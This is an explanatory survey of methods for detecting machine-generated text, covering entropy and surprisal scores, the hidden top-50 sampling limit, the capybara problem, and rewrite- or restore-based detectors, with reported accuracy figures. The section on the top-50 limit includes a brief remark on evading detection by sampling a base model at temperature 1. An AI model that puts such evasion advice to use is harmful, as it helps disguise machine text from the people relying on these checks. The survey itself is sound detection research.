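Suppose that only three words can come next, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the same model is used for both roles. The surprisals below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The entropy is 1.03 nats.

| Word | Probability | Surprisal | Entropy minus surprisal | Surprisal divided by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
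| First | 0.5 | 0.69 | +0.34 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.20 | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1.61 | −0.58 | 1.56 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 1.03 | 0 | 1 |

Both methods count the most likely word as evidence for a machine, because its difference is above 0 and its ratio is below 1. They count the other two words as evidence for a human. Fast-DetectGPT also divides the difference by the standard deviation, which is 0.36 nats here, so the three words would score about 0.92, −0.48 and −1.59 on their own.

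Both methods sum over all the positions in a passage before dividing. The Binoculars score is therefore total surprisal divided by total expected surprisal, not the average of each word's ratio. A position where the next word is almost certain contributes little to either total.

Replacing the second model changes only the denominator. If the new model gave the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected surprisal would rise from 1.03 to 1.08 nats, and the ratio for the most likely word would fall from 0.67 to 0.64.

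### What Fast-DetectGPT achieved in 2023

Bao and colleagues repeated DetectGPT's tests on news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, using five open models from GPT-2 XL to GPT-NeoX. In the white-box setting, Fast-DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.989 and DetectGPT 0.955. On ChatGPT and GPT-4 text, where both detectors had to score with a different model, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.934 and DetectGPT 0.723. Bao and colleagues call each gain a relative improvement of about 75%, meaning that Fast-DetectGPT closed about three quarters of the gap between DetectGPT's score and a perfect score.

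DetectGPT took about 22 hours to process the news articles from the five models, using 100 rewrites of each article. Fast-DetectGPT took just under four minutes, a 340-fold speedup.

DetectGPT was a weak baseline on text from the commercial models. Plain likelihood, scored with GPT-Neo, averaged 0.88 on the ChatGPT and GPT-4 texts, about 0.06 below Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%, but catching 89% of GPT-4's stories required a false positive rate of nearly 10%.

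Entropy alone does no better than guessing, but it improves detection when combined with likelihood. In the white-box tests, entropy alone averaged 0.50 and likelihood alone averaged 0.87. Combining them produced most of the improvement to 0.989, while dividing by the standard deviation added only 0.002. Bao and colleagues explain that log probability varies a lot from one context to the next, and that adding the entropy removes some of this variation. In ChatGPT's news articles, adding the entropy reduced the standard deviation of the tokens' log probabilities from 2.19 to 1.63.

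### Text sampled from the scoring model should score zero

Bao and colleagues explain their results by saying that models tend to choose statistically probable words, while individual people choose words to express meaning and intention, without that bias. They report that machine-generated passages typically score around 3 and human passages close to 0.

The first of these figures is puzzling, because the difference between entropy and surprisal should average zero at any length for text that a model samples from its own probabilities. The model picks each word $v$ with probability $p(v)$, so the average log probability of its choices is $\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is exactly minus the entropy. The difference therefore averages zero at each position, as in the last row of the table above, and so does the sum over any number of positions.

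Human text should score near zero because training fits a model's probabilities to human writing. The surprisal those probabilities predict therefore roughly matches the text's actual surprisal. *When Less is More* (2026) reports that human text tends to lie closer than machine text to the "typical set", the texts whose average surprisal is near the entropy. But samples drawn from a model's unaltered probabilities belong to the typical set too, so something must have made the machine text in these tests more predictable than the source model's probabilities imply.

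A mismatch between models would not normally do it. When a source model with probabilities $q$ writes the text and a different model with probabilities $p$ scores it, the average difference at a position is

$$H(p)-H(q)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. If the two models have similar entropies, the result is negative, and the machine text looks more human than human text does. The average is positive only if the source model's choices are so concentrated on likely words that its lower entropy outweighs the divergence.

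The decoding method, the rule for choosing a word from the model's probabilities, can concentrate them in this way. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) defines the common options. At a temperature of 1, the program draws from the model's actual distribution. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely by raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most likely words. Top-p sampling allows the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share.

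Applied to the three-word example, with a passage of 150 identical positions, these rules would have the following effects on Fast-DetectGPT's score:

| Decoding rule | Chances of the three words | Average difference per position | Score for the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.17 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| Only the top two words | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.14 | 4.9 |

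A small bias at each position is enough to produce a high score, because the bias adds up faster than the random variation. A score of 3 over 150 positions requires an average difference of only a quarter of a standard deviation.

### The hidden top-50 limit

Bao and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8 for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those texts were not samples from the models' actual distributions. The texts from the open models were supposed to be, but Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues (2026) show in *DMAP* that those texts probably weren't sampled that way either.

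DMAP checks whether a text could be an unaltered sample from a given model. For each word in the text, it arranges the candidate words from most to least probable along a scale from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. In the three-word example, the first word occupies 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.8 and the third 0.8 to 1. DMAP then picks a random point within the stretch of the word that appears in the text. If the text is an unaltered sample from the model, these points spread evenly over the scale, and a chi-squared test can measure how far they depart from an even spread. Text limited to likely words has too few points near 1.

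Kempton and colleagues used this to examine published test data and found the same error in most of the leading papers on zero-shot detection, listing DetectGPT, DetectLLM, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and RAID. These papers generated text with Hugging Face's software library, which applied top-k sampling with a limit of 50 words unless the user switched it off. Researchers who thought they were drawing from a model's full distribution were drawing only from its 50 most likely words. This probably also happened with the texts that Su and colleagues compared with their top-p samples.

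Bao and colleagues' figures fit this account. When they deliberately limited the open models to the most likely words, plain likelihood had an average white-box AUROC of 0.92 with a limit of 30 words and 0.89 with a limit of 40. In their main tests, supposedly without a limit, it was 0.87, about what a limit of 50 would produce. The hidden limit is the most likely explanation for the typical score of 3, although Kempton and colleagues don't discuss that figure.

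To see how much the limit matters, Kempton and colleagues generated new continuations of news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories with three newer base models, meaning models without training to follow instructions. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, and each detector scored their text with other models. These are the average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

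| Detector | Top 50 words only | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| DetectGPT | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Binoculars | 0.86 | 0.41 |

Without the limit, all three detectors did worse than guessing in all nine combinations, as the formula above predicts for models with similar entropies. Reversing the decision rule would not help, because the detector would then fail on text from models that do favour likely words. Someone who wants to avoid detection could use a base model at temperature 1, with a carefully written prompt to make up for its lack of instruction training.

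Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025) had already built a detector, *TempTest*, around the traces that decoding leaves. At a temperature of 0.8, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 first become 0.42, 0.22 and 0.13. Before rounding, these add up to 0.78, so the program divides each by 0.78 to make the total 1. Where one word is almost certain, the divisor is close to 1. Because the divisor varies by position, the finished text has a different distribution from the one that sharpening the probabilities of whole texts would produce. TempTest looks for this distortion instead of low surprisal. It performed at least about as well as the leading detectors across various models, datasets and passage lengths. At temperature 1 with no limit on the choice of words, every divisor is 1, so there is no distortion to detect.

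### Why chat models still stand out

Most people use models trained to follow instructions, and these can favour likely words even without a low temperature or a top-k limit. Kempton and colleagues used DMAP with OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta, to examine text from several sources. ChatGPT and the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B used too many words that OPT-125M rated likely, while the base version of Mistral-7B used too many that OPT-125M rated unlikely.

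They then looked for a cause in the training data by training small Pythia base models to answer questions. One version learned from answers written by people, a second from answers that Llama-3.1-8B produced at temperature 1, and a third from answers that Llama produced at temperature 0.7. Only the third version favoured likely words, so training on sharpened text seems able to sharpen the new model too. The experiment used small models and one set of questions, so sharpened training data is only a possible cause of the bias in commercial chat models.

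Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.96 on ChatGPT text but 0.87 on text from the older GPT-3. Bao and colleagues had similarly suggested that instruction training and learning from human feedback might skew ChatGPT towards high-probability words.

### The capybara problem

Hans and colleagues had another reason to compare surprisal with a baseline. A detector usually has the text but not the prompt, so the text can look much more or less surprising than it was to the model that wrote it. A model given "1, 2, 3," will probably continue with "4, 5, 6", which has a very low perplexity whoever writes it. A model asked to write about a capybara that is an astrophysicist will produce words that rarely appear together. Hans and colleagues call this "the capybara problem".

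When given the capybara request, GPT-4 wrote about a Dr. Capy Cosmos who studies black holes. Falcon gave the passage a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine texts, so a detector that relied on perplexity would have attributed it to a person. DetectGPT also misclassified it as human, scoring it 0.14, below its threshold of 0.17. The commercial detector GPTZero put the chance of machine authorship at just under 50%.

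The Binoculars score was 0.73, clearly on the machine side of the 0.901 threshold. If the 2.20 is the numerator of that score, the denominator must have been about 3.0. The passage was unusual, but its words were less surprising than the two Falcon models' predictions implied they would be at those points.

The correction is only partial because the denominator depends on the text so far and not on the prompt. The first appearance of "capybara" still counts as a surprise, and the models' predictions can adjust only after it. Both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT can therefore still fail on text written in response to a prompt that isn't included in their input.

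### How Binoculars performed

On news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It had no training on ChatGPT text, but it outperformed GPTZero and Ghostbuster, a detector trained to catch ChatGPT. On a large public collection of answers to varied instructions, it caught 92% of GPT-3's texts and just under 90% of GPT-4's at the threshold of 0.901.

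Changing the style of the text made little difference. Hans and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write in the voice of the astronomer Carl Sagan, in a deliberately non-robotic tone, and as a pirate. The pirate voice had the largest effect, raising the share of missed texts by only one percentage point. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35 on average, compared with about 1 for human text. Binoculars therefore classifies such strings as human, since a language model would be even less likely to produce them than ordinary human writing.

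Binoculars performed much worse in languages that were rare in its models' training data. In tests that included Bulgarian and Urdu, it rarely flagged human text wrongly but missed much of the machine text. Hans and colleagues attribute this to the Falcon models' weakness in these languages and expect a stronger multilingual pair to do better. A weak model assigns low probability even to fluent text, which would make machine text in those languages score as human.

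### Essays by non-native speakers

False accusations against people writing in a second language are one of the main worries about detectors. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study of commercial detectors by Liang and others, which was published before Binoculars existed and so didn't test it.

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners of English get help with their academic writing. The collection includes each original essay and a version with corrected grammar. Binoculars classified 99.67% of the essays correctly in both versions, and the two sets of scores largely overlapped.

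All of these essays were by people, so an accuracy of 99.67% means a false positive rate of 0.33%, or about one essay in 300. That is far below the 48% to 76% that Liang and others found with different essays and detectors, though it is 33 times the 0.01% rate that Hans and colleagues use for their headline results. Correcting the grammar also doesn't turn a learner's essay into a native speaker's, since the vocabulary and phrasing may stay much the same. The EssayForum result is therefore good evidence that grammatical errors don't affect Binoculars much, but weaker evidence that it treats native and non-native writers alike.

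### Famous texts

Binoculars can also flag human writing that language models have memorised. Hans and colleagues tested 11 famous texts, and three scored low enough to be classified as machine-generated. The US Constitution had the lowest score, 0.76, close to that of GPT-4's capybara story.

Dividing makes the score especially sensitive to this kind of text. Suppose a model gives the next word of a famous passage a probability of 0.99, and ten other words 0.001 each. The surprisal of the correct word is 0.01 nats and the entropy is 0.08, so the ratio is 0.13. The difference is 0.07 nats, much less than the 0.34 for the most likely word in the earlier example. The Constitution's actual score of 0.76 suggests that the Falcon models were much less certain than the model in this example.

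Hans and colleagues argue that flagging such texts is consistent with what the score measures, which is how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced them. For the same reason, Binoculars can also test whether a text was in a model's training data. Whether the flag is a mistake depends on the purpose. It may help a plagiarism checker find a copied passage, but anyone using it to remove machine-written text from a training corpus would wrongly discard the Constitution.

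### When averaging hides the signal

Both methods reduce a passage to a total or an average over all its tokens. In *Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) argue that this step can hide a strong signal. Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

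Suppose human words have an average surprisal of 2.0 in easy contexts and 5.0 in hard ones, while a model's words average 1.8 and 4.8. The model's words are more predictable in both kinds of context. But if 70% of the contexts in the human text are easy and only 60% of those in the model's text are, the overall averages are 2.9 for the human text and 3.0 for the model's. A detector that compared only the overall averages would mistake the human text for the model's.

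Kempton and colleagues found a real example of this in 4,000 texts by people and by GPT-5.4. They scored the texts with OPT-125M and sorted the contexts into 50 groups by hidden vector, the list of numbers that the model's last internal layer produces just before it predicts the next word. Similar contexts have similar vectors. Overall, GPT-5.4's tokens had a slightly higher average log probability than human ones, −3.05 compared with −3.22. In the largest group the gap was much wider, −1.18 compared with −1.78. In some other groups GPT-5.4's tokens had the lower average, −4.65 compared with −4.13 in one of them. Average log probability varied more between groups than between human and GPT-5.4 text.

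Their remedy is to interpret each token's score in light of its context before adding anything up. For each position, they summarise the context in 30 numbers. Of these, 25 come from the hidden vector, and the other five are the probabilities of the top five candidates for the next word. Two small neural networks then predict how token scores are distributed in such a context, one for human text and one for text from a particular source model. With $g_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $z_i$ for its context, the calibrated score is

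$$\sum_i \log\frac{P(g_i\mid z_i,\text{machine})}{P(g_i\mid z_i,\text{human})}.$$

Kempton and colleagues invert the fraction, so a high score indicates human text. The fraction estimates part of the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The method leaves out the other part, which is the evidence from how often each kind of context occurs in human and machine text.

They tested it on the first 200 tokens of each text, using RAID's prompts with three models from 2026. The AUROCs before and after calibration were:

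| Token score | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.56 → 0.92 | 0.51 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.94 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.63 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.87 |
| DMAP | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.96 |

The Fast-DetectGPT row uses a simplified version that averages the differences between entropy and surprisal without dividing by the standard deviation. Calibrated surprisal did better than calibrated Fast-DetectGPT on all three models. Subtracting the entropy roughly corrects for context, and it seems to become unnecessary, or even harmful, once a better correction is available.

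The improvement is less impressive at low false positive rates. When 1% of human texts were wrongly flagged, calibration raised the share of GPT-5.4 texts that Fast-DetectGPT detected from 8% to 19%. The calibrated DMAP detector detected 55%.

Without calibration, both original methods do much worse on text from newer models. In the same set-up, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.96 for ChatGPT to 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for GPT-5.4. Kempton and colleagues attribute the decline to newer chat models being less overconfident, and so favouring likely words less. Binoculars reached 0.69 on GPT-5.4, 0.54 on Gemini and 0.63 on Claude. However, Kempton and colleagues ran it with a newer pair of Falcon models than the original, and it reached only 0.89 on ChatGPT text, so its low scores may be partly due to the choice of models or the short passages.

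The 200-token cap was partly meant to avoid a flaw in Fast-DetectGPT's score. The score's numerator grows roughly in proportion to passage length, while its denominator grows only a little faster than the square root of the length. A longer passage can therefore get a more extreme score without being any more machine-like per word, which distorts comparisons when the human and machine texts differ in length.

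Calibration needs sample texts from each source model, so the method is no longer zero-shot. When Kempton and colleagues tested calibrated Fast-DetectGPT on a subject area missing from its training data, such as recipes or poetry, its average AUROC on GPT-5.4 text fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Calibration improved every score on the newer models, but it lowered the simplified Fast-DetectGPT's score on ChatGPT text from 0.97 to 0.95.

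It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from averaging. A rival method, DALD, trains the scoring model on text from the source model and then applies Fast-DetectGPT as usual, including the averaging. It reached 0.89 on GPT-5.4, 0.96 on Gemini and 0.94 on Claude, far above ordinary Fast-DetectGPT and close to calibrated DMAP. When the test combined texts from all three models, DALD caught 46% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 23% for calibrated DMAP. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having sample texts from the source models, however a detector uses them.

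*When Less is More* provides separate evidence that including some tokens in the average can make detection worse. Removing low-entropy tokens, where the model gave most of the probability to a few options, could substantially improve detection on news articles. The effect appeared with weaker source models. The paper proposes that these models' entropies are poorly calibrated, which makes expected surprisal a bad baseline.

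## Detectors that ask a model to rewrite or restore the text

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars need a probability for every token, but companies that sell access to a model often hide those probabilities. A detector can instead score the text with an open model, or use only a model's written output. Detectors that use only written output give a model all or part of the suspect text and ask for a rewrite, a new ending or a repaired copy. As with reconstruction error for images, a result close to the original suggests that a model wrote the original.

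### Raidar: counting the edits

In *Raidar*, Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite passages with short prompts such as "Help me polish this". The model changed human writing more than machine writing. They attribute this to the low surprisal of machine text, whose phrasing is already what a language model would tend to produce, so a rewrite changes little of it.

This doesn't mean the machine text is better. Three people compared human and machine versions of 20 restaurant and shop reviews and 20 research abstracts. They preferred the machine's review 53% of the time, but its abstract 27% of the time.

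Raidar measures the change with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For an original $x$ and a rewrite $s$, the similarity is

$$D(x,s)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Levenshtein}(x,s)}{\max(|x|,|s|)},$$

where $|x|$ and $|s|$ are the lengths in characters. Suppose a model rewrites "The kettle began to whistle" as "The kettle began whistling". Deleting "to" and a space takes three edits, and turning the final "e" into "ing" takes three more. The longer sentence has 27 characters, so the similarity is $1-6/27$, or about 0.78. An unchanged sentence would score 1.

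Raidar also counts the word sequences that the two versions share. It collects these scores for several rewriting prompts and passes them to a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. Raidar therefore isn't zero-shot, although the classifier's only input is how much each text changed.

Mao and colleagues tried two other measures. In the first, the model rewrites the text to mean the opposite, then reverses the meaning again, and the detector compares the result with the original. In the second, the model rewrites the text several times, and the detector measures how much the rewrites differ from each other. Neither was consistently better than counting edits.

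The Raidar paper reports F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flags that are correct. Raidar scored 0.95 on Python code, 0.88 on reviews and 0.82 on abstracts, but only 0.65 on student essays, 0.63 on creative writing and 0.60 on news. It beat DetectGPT and Ghostbuster on all six. The creative writing and news scores are still poor, since flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.60 on the creative writing and about 0.57 on the news.

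### DNA-GPT: regenerating the ending

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DNA-GPT*, cut a passage in half and have the suspected source model continue the first half several times. If that model wrote the passage, some of the new endings should repeat phrases from the real one. The score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=4}^{25} n\log n\;\frac{|G_n(Y_k)\cap G_n(Y_0)|}{|Y_k|\,|G_n(Y_0)|},$$

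where $Y_0$ is the real ending, $Y_1,\dots,Y_K$ are the new ones, and $G_n(Y)$ is the set of sequences of $n$ consecutive words in $Y$. The factor $n\log n$ gives more weight to long matches, so a shared ten-word sequence has about four times the weight of a shared four-word one.

The matching phrases can also give a teacher evidence to examine and judge, which a bare score can't. In one machine-written answer to a medical question, three of 20 new endings shared long stretches with the original.

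With ten new endings for each text and no access to the prompts, DNA-GPT reached an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-4's answers to science questions from Reddit and 0.94 on its news writing. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 85% of the answers but only 12% of the news. The method requires the user to know which model to suspect. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that without the original prompt, the regenerated text drifts away from the original.

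### Why one threshold fails across subjects

How much a model changes a text depends on the kind of text as well as on who wrote it. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rewrite*, suggest that the strict style of legal documents leaves little to rewrite even when a person wrote them. An edit threshold that works for product reviews could therefore flag a lawyer's own writing as model-generated. Text with many mistakes carries the opposite risk of looking human, because the model makes more corrections to it. For this reason, Mao and colleagues expect Raidar not to penalise less fluent writers.

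The method's performance can depend heavily on how the threshold is set. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), the report on a detection contest, includes a Raidar-style baseline that compares edit distances with a single threshold. The baseline's F1 was 0.85 when the organisers based the threshold on the maximum edit distance and 0.53 when they used the median.

Li and colleagues tackled the problem by training the rewriter. They collected 200 human paragraphs from each of 21 domains, such as finance, sport and cookery, and had four models produce a version of each. They then trained Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model, to change human paragraphs as much as possible and machine paragraphs as little as possible. With $F$ for the rewriter and $D$ here for edit distance, the aim is to maximise

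$$D(x_{\text{human}},F(x_{\text{human}}))-D(x_{\text{machine}},F(x_{\text{machine}})).$$

Training works by small, continuous adjustments, but edit distance changes only in whole steps. Li and colleagues therefore replace edit distance with the surprisal of the original text under the rewriter. Training lowers this surprisal for machine text and raises it for human text, on the assumption that a model tends to reproduce text it can easily predict.

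Surprisal can rise without limit, so a model trained this way may start to produce rambling rewrites of everything. To prevent this, training uses only human texts whose surprisal is below a cut-off and machine texts whose surprisal is above it. This raised the average AUROC over the 21 domains from 0.86 to 0.90.

Training the rewriter reduced the standard deviation of the best threshold across domains from 0.75 to 0.44, so a single threshold fits better but still not perfectly. The trained rewriter beat Fast-DetectGPT in 20 domains, all except legal documents.

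Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier of the same size on the same data. It had the highest AUROC of any detector on familiar kinds of text and the lowest on a separate collection with different domains and source models. The trained rewriter did better on that collection, but training more of its parameters also improved its results on familiar text and worsened them on unfamiliar text.

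### Learn-to-Distance: a geometric account

*Learn-to-Distance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains the measure of difference between a text and its rewrite, and leaves the rewriting model unchanged. It starts from a geometric explanation of why rewriting helps detect model-generated text.

We can picture every text as a point in space, and the texts that a particular model would write as a flat surface in that space. Most human texts lie off the surface. Rewriting moves a text $x$ to the nearest point on the surface, $\Pi(x)$, then shifts it along the surface by a small random error of at most $\epsilon$ to give the rewrite, $R(x)$.

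A human text must move at least as far as the surface, so $|x-R(x)|\ge|x-\Pi(x)|$. A machine text is already there, so it moves by at most $\epsilon$. Averaging over texts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}|x-R(x)|-\mathbb{E}_{\text{machine}}|x-R(x)|\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}|x-\Pi(x)|-\epsilon.$$

If human texts are 5 units from the surface on average and the error is at most 1, the average gap is at least 4.

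This argument doesn't depend on the prompt, because a different prompt produces a different machine text that is still on the surface. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with detectors based on log probability, which have to score the text without its prompt.

The argument assumes that rewriting barely changes machine text, whatever prompt produced it, but Mao and colleagues had already found a counterexample. When they asked GPT-3.5 for code that another rewrite would change a lot, Raidar's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.26. Training on more varied prompts restored it to 0.89. The flat surface is also a simplification. An alternative version of the proof uses a curved surface and assumes that machine text varies in fewer independent ways than human text. Under these assumptions, few human texts lie close enough to the surface to look machine-written.

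### Why a learned distance helps

An ideal measure would give a distance of zero between any two texts by the model and a large distance between a model's text and a human one. But edit distance can be large even between two machine versions of the same paragraph, because they can use quite different words. The ideal measure also depends on the source model, since each model has its own surface.

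Learn-to-Distance approximates this ideal with

$$d_\phi(x,s)=\left|\frac{\log p_\phi(x)}{\mathrm{len}(x)}-\frac{\log p_\phi(s)}{\mathrm{len}(s)}\right|,$$

where lengths are in tokens and $p_\phi$ is a language model trained for the purpose. This is the gap between the two texts' log-perplexities. Training adjusts $p_\phi$ to make the gap large between human texts and their rewrites and small between machine texts and theirs. If a machine text has a log-perplexity of 2.0 and its rewrite 2.1, the distance is 0.1. For a human text at 4.5 with a rewrite at 2.1, it is 2.4. Changes in wording matter only if they change the log-perplexity.

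The detector has Google's open model Gemma-2-9B rewrite the text four times, then averages the distances between the original and each rewrite. A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text.

Zhou and colleagues tested it in 111 settings. The first 84 pair Li and colleagues' 21 domains with the four source models. These are the average AUROCs, with ImBD, a trained descendant of Fast-DetectGPT, for comparison:

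| Source model | Learn-to-Distance | ImBD | Raidar | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Rewriting alone doesn't guarantee good detection. On text from Llama and Gemini, Raidar did much worse than Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no rewrites. The trained rewriter from Learning to Rewrite reached 0.90 over the same domains, compared with 0.97 for Learn-to-Distance. That comparison uses Li and colleagues' published figures, so the gap also reflects differences in the rewriting model and training data.

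In the other 27 settings, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote, expanded or polished human-written news, Wikipedia text and stories. Learn-to-Distance averaged 0.99, ImBD 0.95 and Raidar 0.88. ImBD did slightly better on Claude's versions of the Wikipedia text.

The paper's main result is a "relative improvement" of 54% to 75% over the strongest rival, depending on the source model. As in the Fast-DetectGPT results, this is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC that the new method closes, so a small gain over a good rival produces a large percentage. On Gemini's stories, the AUROC rose from 0.987 to 0.993, a relative improvement of 46%. Zhou and colleagues report only AUROCs, so their results don't show how much machine text the detector would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

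Without training, the same distance formula averaged only 0.63 in the 27 settings, so training accounts for most of the method's accuracy. But the untrained formula does not represent fixed distances well, because Raidar's edit-based scores reached 0.88 with the same rewrites. The trained distance's advantage over a good fixed measure is closer to 0.11 than to 0.36.

### Disrupt-and-Recover: repairing shuffled text

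A request to polish a text doesn't specify how much the model should change. *D&R* (Disrupt-and-Recover; Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task with a correct answer. It scrambles the text, has a model restore it, and checks how close the result is to the original.

The scrambling shuffles words only within short chunks, which Papernotes' *D&R*, a summary of the method, describes as the stretches between punctuation marks. For example, "When the kettle began to whistle, she turned off the gas" might become "began whistle the When to kettle, gas the turned she off". The six words before the comma have 720 possible orders and the five after it have 120, for 86,400 combinations. Shuffling the whole sentence would allow about 20 million. The smaller range makes the original order easier to recover but still leaves the model many orders to choose from.

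A language model then restores the shuffled text in a single call, and the detector compares the result with the original in meaning and structure. The detector doesn't need the model's probabilities, and the shuffling can be done without a model. Luminol-AIDetect also shuffles text, but it measures how much the shuffling raises the perplexity instead of having a model restore the text.

The method relies on what Sun and colleagues call posterior concentration. A scrambled text can be restored in many ways, and the model gives each some probability. The method assumes that for machine text most of this probability falls on versions close to the original, while for human text it is more spread out. Even one attempt is then informative, because if 80% of the probability lies near the original, a single restoration will be close to it four times in five. The theoretical support for the method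 depends on this assumption, which has to be tested by experiment.

Across four datasets and six source models, the detector's AUROC was 0.96 on long texts and 0.87 on short ones. The best competing detector scored 0.08 lower on long texts and 0.14 lower on short ones. The larger lead on short texts is the more useful result because short texts contain less evidence, which makes them harder for most detectors.

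### Restoring the hidden prompt

A detector can also try to make up for not having the prompt that produced a text. *DPIC* (2023) has a model guess the prompt from the text and then write a new answer to it. EchoPrompt, a detector from *Once a Response, Always a Response* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, August 2026), more simply puts the same generic introduction in front of every text. The introduction begins "You are a helpful, versatile, and intelligent AI assistant" and presents what follows as a response to a user's request.

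EchoPrompt needs two open models, a base model and its instruction-trained version. The instruction-trained model scores the text with the introduction in place, and the base model scores the text alone. With $c$ for the introduction, the score is the average over tokens of

$$\log P_{\text{inst}}(x_t\mid c,x_{<t})-\log P_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The second term corrects for wording that any model would predict easily. If a text averages −2.0 under the first model and −2.6 under the second, it scores 0.6. A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

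Bao, Ren and colleagues tested whether the introduction itself has an effect by comparing the same base model's probabilities with and without it. In all four small models they tried, the introduction raised the probability of machine text more than that of human text.

With Llama-3-8B and its instruction-trained version, EchoPrompt's AUROC averaged 0.956 over five test sets. Binoculars reached 0.901 with the same models. IRM, which also compares a base model with its instruction-trained version, came closest at 0.949, so much of EchoPrompt's accuracy may come from the pair of models rather than the introduction. EchoPrompt's lead over IRM was larger at a false positive rate of 1%, where it detected 82% of machine texts and IRM detected 73%.

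EchoPrompt needs token probabilities, so it isn't an output-only method. It gets them from open models, so it can still check text from a commercial model whose own probabilities are unavailable. It doesn't recover the actual prompt.

### Cost, access and length of text

| Method | What the detector needs | Work for each text |
|---|---|---|
| Raidar | Any capable model's output; labelled examples | One or more rewrites |
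| DNA-GPT | The suspected source model's output | 5–10 new endings |
| Learning to Rewrite | An open model to train; labelled examples | One rewrite |
| Learn-to-Distance | An open model to train; labelled examples | Four rewrites, then scoring |
| Disrupt-and-Recover | A model's output | One recovery |
| EchoPrompt | Token probabilities from two open models | Two scoring runs |

Rewriting a text takes much longer than scoring it, because the model has to produce the new text one token at a time. Li and colleagues' rewriter took 13.5 seconds for a 120-word text. Zhou and colleagues measured 6.5 seconds per text for Learn-to-Distance and 6.3 for Raidar. Fast-DetectGPT took about a quarter of a second in Tang and colleagues' tests, though on different texts and equipment. The delay hardly matters for a few suspicious essays, but one machine would need about 75 days to process a million documents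 at 6.5 seconds each.

The methods also suit different lengths. Raidar's F1 on reviews was 0.74 even for texts of about ten words and generally rose with length, but on student essays it fell beyond about 125 words. Yang and colleagues tested DNA-GPT on passages of 1,000 to 2,000 characters and warn that it may be unreliable outside that range. Cutting a very short text in half gives the model little to continue from and leaves little text to compare with its continuation.

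### When the rewriter isn't the source model

DetectGPT lost much of its accuracy when it scored text with a model other than the one that wrote it. Rewriting seems less sensitive to this mismatch. Mao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rewrite code, reviews and abstracts from five source models, and trained a separate classifier on text from each. The average F1 was 0.88 both on text from GPT-3.5 and on text from the other four.

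The classifier's training data mattered more. Average F1 across the five source models fell to 0.72 when the classifier was tested on text from a model left out of its training data. That average includes GPT-3.5, which was also the rewriter. The amount of editing that marks a text as machine-written therefore seems to vary between source models, even with the same rewriter.

The choice of rewriter also clearly affected detection. On GPT-3.5's text, F1 was 0.88 with GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, 0.78 with LLaMA 2 and 0.74 with Ada, a small early OpenAI model. Mao and colleagues conclude that larger models make better rewriters. GPT-3.5's higher score is more likely due to its general ability than to rewriting its own text, because it worked just as well on other models' text.

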